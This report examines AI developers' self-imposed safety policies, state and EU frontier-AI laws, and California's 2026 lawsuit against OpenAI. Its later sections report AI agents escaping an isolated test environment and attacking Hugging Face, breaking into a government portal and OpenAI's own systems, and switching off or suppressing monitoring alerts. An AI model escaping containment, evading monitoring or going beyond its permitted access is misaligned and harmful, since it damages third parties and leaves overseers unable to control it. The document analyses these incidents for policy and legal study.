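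A model could be in use before even a compulsory outside review is finished, so the review is not a hold point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then share it with the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers get it within a week of that step and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants the outside review to take place before the board's. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Trust must both also approve the report.

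The definition of "highly capable" helps determine when outsiders must be involved, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would produce two years' growth, or 81-fold, in one year.

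If researchers ran out of easy improvements, progress might fall to half its usual speed without AI tools but stay at its usual speed with them. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed in that case, even though the tools had doubled the pace. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and a steady overall pace suggests that the trend will continue. This choice is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing much of the company's research before the definition requires anyone outside the company to read an unredacted report.

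Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than the policy demands. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods in one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have. These researchers could notice a missed deadline without waiting for the company to disclose it.

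### Did the Mythos release break the policy?

Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, inside the company on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. It announced the model on 7 April and published an analysis of its risks the same day. In the model's system card (a kind of model card), Anthropic explained that it would not make the model generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Selected partners would use it for defensive cybersecurity.

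A post that month on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argued that the analysis was probably late. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the risks. Several partners had been using Mythos for weeks before the announcement. If that counted as public deployment, the discussion was weeks overdue.

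In the comments on the post, one reader replied that a public deployment naturally means one that the general public can use, which Mythos was not. Anthropic's risk analysis likewise described the release as a limited preview for certain customers. Others pointed out that Anthropic had cited this same duty in its system card to explain why it was publishing the analysis, which suggests that the company regarded the April release as public. The first reader thought Anthropic might have copied the passage from an earlier system card, or drafted it while still planning a general release.

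The post also considered a second deadline. Anthropic had to publish within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published 42 days after internal use began, but the policy set no date for making the determination, so the post's author could not tell whether Anthropic had missed the deadline. The author thought the details mattered mainly as a sign of whether the company could follow its own checklist.

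Neither breach is proven. As with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the dispute depends on the meaning of a word that the company chose but did not define. Anthropic could settle both points for the future by counting any access from outside the company as public and starting the 30 days on the first day of internal use, but version 3.4 makes neither change.

### Can a company bind itself?

Critics argue that a duty does not bind a company that can rewrite it, because the company would probably do what an easy rule requires anyway and can amend the rule if following it becomes difficult. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of retreating from its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that two Nobel laureates were among the supporters and that the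 signatories questioned the removal of the promise to pause.

Amending the policy exposes Anthropic to scrutiny, because it has to publish each new version with a record of the changes. Readers found two unclear passages in version 3.0, and the company revised both within six weeks. Several later amendments made the policy stricter, for example by giving the Trust new powers and requiring disclosure when material has been removed from a public report. Others loosened it. Version 3.0 promised full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, whereas version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees.

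Criticism may be too weak a deterrent when the stakes are high. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale despite the criticism. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

The Mythos decision can support either side. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back its best model, and Amodei has cited this as evidence that the company accepts real costs for safety. But the system card, as quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, states that the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

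Anthropic could make the policy harder to weaken without waiting for a law. It can currently publish a change on the day it takes effect. A notice period of several months would stop it from relaxing a rule just as it began to apply. The Trust could also have a veto over amendments, as it already has over outside reviewers. The veto would have to cover its own removal, or the board could abolish it and then amend the policy. A veto would also slow the correction of honest mistakes, and the policy has needed many corrections.

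Other developers have much the same freedom. AiNews reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly comparable frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Under the Seoul commitments, both companies can change their approach without outside consent. At least one other developer also ties its duties to its competitors' conduct, as Anthropic does.

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties, rather than developers themselves, to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies.

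Anthropic has written a separate document to comply with existing laws that require developers to follow a published framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reports, considers this document weaker than the scaling policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. If he is right, Anthropic's promises about using models like Mythos internally, before any customer has access, are only in the scaling policy, which the company can amend by itself.

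## Laws that hold AI developers to safety frameworks

Anthropic can amend its scaling policy by itself, but since January 2026 a Californian law has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. Although each company still writes its own framework, breaking it now violates state law. Similarly, an American hospital violates its nuclear materials licence if it ignores the procedures in its own licence application.

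New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to evaluate risky models regardless of what they have promised.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in California in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

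California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue, including that of affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers.

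A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

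The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. But the Act sets no thresholds and requires no particular tests, so a company could comply with a framework much less demanding than its rivals'.

The Act also sets dates for several documents:

- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a transparency report. This summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A model card containing the same information is enough.
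- Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.
- Within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", a developer must report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
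- At least once a year, a large developer must review its framework.

SB 53's rule on transparency reports would have helped with the dispute over when Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was due. Under the rule, the report is due when a developer makes a model available to any third party for use. The rule exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Google did say it wanted feedback, but a release to the whole public would be difficult to fit into an exception for testers. The Act also avoids the word "public", the word that caused the argument over Claude Mythos.

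Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, misleads people, or fails to report an incident or publish a required document. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. The Act does not specify how to count violations when a breach lasts for weeks.

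The state may have trouble detecting breaches. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. The summaries of internal risk are confidential, and companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe and justify what they remove.

Employees may therefore be the best source of information, as a whistleblower was at Hamaoka. The Act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

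### Changing the framework

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the justification to be sound, although the ban on misleading statements presumably applies to it.

The 30 days start when the company makes the change, so it might relax a rule, release a model under the new rule and tell the public a few weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the version on its website at the time of the release. The Act does not settle this question. A rule that changes take effect only after publication would settle it.

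The freedom to amend gives companies an incentive to promise little. A company that promises to test its models every month breaks the law if it misses a month, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". Hospitals applying for nuclear materials licences have a similar incentive.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, defends the Californian approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be wrong, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather that evidence. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, and government bodies then check their claims.

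The law does more to support trust in AI developers than to check their conduct. Singer's group accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The group's members know the subject well, but not all are independent of it. Among the report's writers and advisers, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the Office of Emergency Services.

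### An escape that nobody had to report

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this.

Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED treats OpenAI's test as one of these. That is debatable because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack and had not asked them to escape. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have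 had to show that the models used deception against OpenAI, and exploiting a security flaw isn't necessarily deceptive.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. More broadly, nobody outside the companies can tell how often models have escaped without causing enough harm to require a report. Such near misses can be valuable warnings, as the ruptured duct on another Nimrod aircraft was in 2004.

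### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. The Illinois law, SB 315, is also based on SB 53 but adds an audit requirement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
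| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can move the quarterly summaries to another schedule | Developer | Developer, if the state agrees | Developer, if the state agrees |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off that determination. The 30-day deadline in Anthropic's scaling policy has no such safeguard.

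New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut both penalties by 90% and limited the main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. California's office can write rules only on accepting federal incident reporting in place of the state's own.

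Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework.

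The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The White House accord sets no such standards.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain which information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Under these rules, QinetiQ would have had to either state in writing that it had not read BAE's reports on the Nimrod or lie.

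The developer must show the auditor any unredacted documents the auditor reasonably needs, but it can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The biggest limitation is that the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

### The European Union's AI Act

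The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to misuse it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Arab48 (2026), a news site, notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market.

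To help companies comply, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties it covers whether or not they sign. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and to send a report on each new model to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

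Companies write frameworks under both the code and SB 53, but the two differ in what happens when a company weakens its framework. In California, the new version becomes the standard that the company must meet. In the EU, the company still has to evaluate its models and reduce their risks, because those duties are in the statute. The statute's wording is broad, however, so the Commission and companies may disagree about how much evaluation is enough. British nuclear operators and their regulator have the same kind of argument over "adequate arrangements".

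The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September 2026, a spokesman said the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

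The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Unlike the regulator at Hamaoka, it would then not have to rely on results that a company had selected.

### Fines and the cost of delay

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the opening section, has worldwide revenue of $10 billion a year. The largest European fine would be 3% of that, or $300 million, while the largest Californian fine would be $1 million, which is 0.01% of its revenue, or less than an hour's sales. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the European maximum is €15 million instead of 3%.

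Complying saves money only if it costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. In the opening example, finishing the tests on time would have cost Larkfield $2 million. Delaying a major release could cost much more, say $50 million, a little under two days' revenue. The table shows how likely a maximum fine must be for complying to be cheaper for Larkfield.

| Maximum fine for one violation | Complying costs $2 million | Complying costs $50 million |
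|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | Fine too small even if certain | Fine too small even if certain |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation: $3 million | 67% | Fine too small even if certain |
| European Union: $300 million | 0.7% | 17% |

The Californian fine is too small to make compliance the cheaper option in either case. To match the $50 million cost, the attorney general would have to prove 50 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each. The European fine easily exceeds the cost of the overdue tests, but it might not deter Larkfield from skipping an evaluation to save a major release if the company thought its chance of getting caught was below about one in six.

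Actual fines may be far below these limits, as they often are in American nuclear regulation. But the Commission has imposed large fines under other digital laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

A proven violation could also help anyone else suing the developer. Losing access to the European market could cost Larkfield much more than $300 million. In California, lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation may matter more than the small fine.

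Larkfield can legally avoid the Californian penalty for its two unfinished tests, as long as it has not misled anyone about them. It can do this by changing "every three months" in its framework to "regularly" before the deadline on 30 June, and publishing the new version with its reasons. Under the AI Act, changing the wording would not help if the Commission concluded that Larkfield had failed to evaluate its model properly.

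### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the Californian law?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

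The group argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating requires safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. If it had not, OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the new model's safety report. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

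The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the rule ambiguous.

Critics are right that OpenAI could have amended its framework and published its reasons first, then released the same model without any argument over compliance. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. However, a clumsy sentence does not prove a violation, and a court would have to decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model.

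OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence, because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith but not failures to follow a framework. A company that sincerely misread its own rule could still be liable, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they did the same with frameworks, companies would have a reason to write clearly, whereas giving companies the benefit of the doubt would make vague drafting safer.

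Unlike the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos, this one can go to court, but only the attorney general can bring the case. The attorney general's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's report, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Other laws may give states a stronger case. On 4 August 2026, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, warning that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports about disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and about staff struggling to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. California took OpenAI to court that November.

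### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of receiving its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

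When the Commission requests information from a developer, it must state what it wants to know, set a deadline for the reply, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. It can therefore investigate without waiting for a whistleblower or a published mistake, which the Californian office cannot do.

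The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). That number may overstate the size of the safety inquiry, because Mondaq reports that those requests concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. A separate set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received the separate set, though they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

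Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October and noted that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The requests may lead to formal investigations, but they are not evidence that companies have tested their models any better.

### No permission needed to begin

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. California's transparency report must be online by the time of release, but no official has to read it first, so a company can release the model as soon as it publishes the report.

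New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, though their systems are more like a register of companies. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no evidence about safety, and neither law provides for refusing it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

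A regulator keeping a list of overdue evaluations could still use the register to find out which companies have to do them and whom to call. The register would not stop a company from releasing a model before an evaluation was finished.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, but it too can act only after deciding that something is wrong. Restricting or recalling a model may be difficult once hospitals, banks and software companies depend on it, just as the FDA finds it hard to withdraw a drug that patients are taking. The Commission would also have to gather evidence while the model remained in use, whereas EDF had to produce the evidence for Hunterston while its reactor was off.

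## California's 2026 suit against OpenAI: safety statements tested in court

OpenAI did not need permission to test the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's SB 53 apparently did not require it to report the break-in. But on 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under two older bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids, among other things, businesses from misleading the public. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that endangers a whole community.

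Bonta wants to hold OpenAI to its own description of its safety precautions. The company has defended its conduct, and no court has ruled on whether it broke the law, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Most of what follows is therefore allegation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Hundreds of agents escaped the environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

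In this case the safety evaluation itself caused the harm, whereas in most of the earlier cases the danger was that an organisation had evaluated late or badly and missed something. A developer testing how well a model can hack has good reason to remove some safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack won't reveal its ability. The test environment and the people monitoring it then have to make up for the missing safeguards.

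Nobody disputes that the attack happened, but the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have expected it. OpenAI and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, both called it "unprecedented", while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". It could have been both unprecedented and foreseeable. Bonta's strongest allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If he proves that, OpenAI had a specific warning as well as a general one.

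### The alleged gap between words and practice

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The office also alleges that the company described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as strong enough to keep a model from getting out.

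The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and pressed ahead when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. On this theory, the company's safety assurances misled customers and the public, whether or not anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive them.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission helps the state, but whether it shows deception depends on what the company had promised. A company that checks a sample of its agents' activity once a week could truthfully say "We monitor our agents" but not "we monitor our agents constantly". Bonta will need the exact wording and date of each statement, and evidence of what OpenAI was doing on that date.

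His office makes its allegations on "information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for claims they believe but have no first-hand knowledge of. This is normal at the start of a case, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI has yet publicly compared the company's internal policies with its test records.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the state has quoted the company correctly, the figure is one of the more reliable facts in the case, because OpenAI had the most reason to keep it low.

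The meaning of the figure of 80 is less clear. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might include an agent that opened a forbidden website and did nothing there. The number of tests also matters, because 80 failures in 1,000 tests would be a much higher rate than 80 in ten million.

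At least some of the other incidents were serious. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports from the complaint that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The state also alleges that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

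Bonta has a count of these incidents but no list of them. His office subpoenaed OpenAI for details. It alleges that the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to describe in detail all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Both may be right, since the state refers to more than one subpoena.

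OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. A briefing is a poor substitute for the incident records because the company chooses what to discuss, much as BAE did at its handover meetings for the Nimrod. But a company may have legitimate reasons to redact those records, such as protecting a customer or hiding a weakness it has not fixed. A judge can review the redactions and decide whether they are justified.

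### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

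The first complaint has some truth to it. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their allegations, including that one agent tried to hack a university's digital library and another made a false report to the Philadelphia police.

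However, being singled out is a weak defence to a claim of deception. If OpenAI described its testing inaccurately, that description is still inaccurate even if a rival also misdescribed its own testing. The argument is stronger on whether OpenAI was careless, because a problem that every careful developer runs into may be very hard to prevent. But if other developers had met the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

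OpenAI's published reports count in its favour as evidence of openness, but the state has also used the company's disclosures to build its case. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less after an accident. That would be risky if the victim had already gone public, as Hugging Face had, but silence could look much safer if nobody outside the company had noticed the escape.

### Two old laws, without SB 53

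The complaint's caption and introduction do not mention SB 53, and neither do press accounts of the two claims. This may be because SB 53's own ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with published frameworks. A claim about loose monitoring of experiments may fit neither category, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers nearly any business practice.

The state could still bring SB 53 into the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can generally base a claim on a breach of another statute. In 2025 Bonta issued two advisories reminding AI businesses that existing California law applied to them, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

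| Claim | What California has to show | Where OpenAI can push back |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | The statements about testing were likely to deceive reasonable people | The wording was too vague to mislead, or was accurate when OpenAI used it |
| Unlawful or unfair conduct | OpenAI broke another law, or did harm that outweighed the benefits | The tests exist to make models safer |
| Public nuisance | Unsafe testing unreasonably interferes with a considerable number of people | The agents reached few outside systems, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls |

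The deception claim is probably the easiest of the three to prove. The attorney general does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements and lost money. To convict someone of hacking under federal law, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the person gained access intentionally, which would be difficult if the agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions.

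It is less certain that statements about research fall under consumer law. The California Attorney General's Office cited both the Unfair Competition Law and the state's separate false-advertising statute in its complaint against the genetic testing company 23andMe. The caption of the OpenAI complaint omits the false-advertising statute. Bonta's lawyers may have thought descriptions of laboratory tests were too unlike advertisements for ChatGPT for that statute to cover them.

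They have some support from a case against Nike. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a campaigner to sue Nike under these laws over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that free speech protected the statements because they were part of a public debate. The court treated them as commercial speech because they came from a business, concerned its own operations and were aimed at customers. Bonta can make a similar argument, since OpenAI sells its models to companies that care about security. Nike settled the following year, before any court decided whether its statements were false.

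The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) objects to the public having to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A hospital that buys better defences against stray AI agents pays for them whether or not it has read OpenAI's statements. But the state has to show that the danger is real and widespread, and much of its case concerns harm that has not happened, such as attacks on power grids.

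### What a court could order

Bonta is asking for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. NPR refers to "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and equitable relief.

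The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If the court instead counted each customer who saw a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Judges can set a lower amount per violation, and usually have to when there are millions of violations.

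Profits are just as hard to calculate, because an agent in a test earns nothing. The state would have to show how much faster or more cheaply OpenAI developed a product by skimping on monitoring, and what that advantage was worth.

An injunction could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and adopt other safeguards. The order would be binding and OpenAI could not amend it alone, so it would work rather like a licence condition. If it barred OpenAI from testing its most capable agents until an independent expert had approved the test environment, it would also create a hold point. But a judge has no inspectors and would need the expert or the state to report breaches.

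Ho also hopes the suit will produce a fuller account of what happened. Before a trial, each side has to give the other relevant documents, so OpenAI could no longer respond only with blog posts. The public might still learn little, because judges can keep sensitive documents confidential and the parties may settle first.

### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

In the first version of the Larkfield example, the quarterly tests were only a promise on the company's website. Missing the deadline did not breach any duty to test, but it made the promise a false statement. If customers rely on such statements to choose a supplier, the attorney general can sue over the false statement.

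Deception law enforces the promise only indirectly, because it prohibits the false description but does not require the evaluation. Larkfield could therefore comply by finishing the tests or by correcting the website. A promise about the future is harder to enforce. If Larkfield had written in March that it intended to finish by 30 June, and meant it, missing the date would not make the March statement a lie. The statement would become misleading if Larkfield let readers believe that the tests were complete.

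The safest course for a developer is therefore to promise less, as it is under SB 53. A court would probably treat a statement as vague as "We take testing seriously" as mere boasting. A developer that says nothing about its tests gives the state even less to use against it, though it could still face a nuisance claim. If two companies have equally poor monitoring, the one that published details faces more legal risk, even though the public knows more about it.

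This effect has limits, because large customers ask their suppliers how they test, and a developer that will not answer may lose the sale. Laws like SB 53 also require the biggest developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, so they cannot stay silent altogether. Disclosure laws and deception law work better together than alone, because a company must then make statements and can be punished if they are false.

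Deception law is also slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, over alleged misstatements made before it. No official had the job of checking OpenAI's monitoring against its policies. An official who did so in June might have found the gap before Hugging Face did.

### Other states and the federal inquiry

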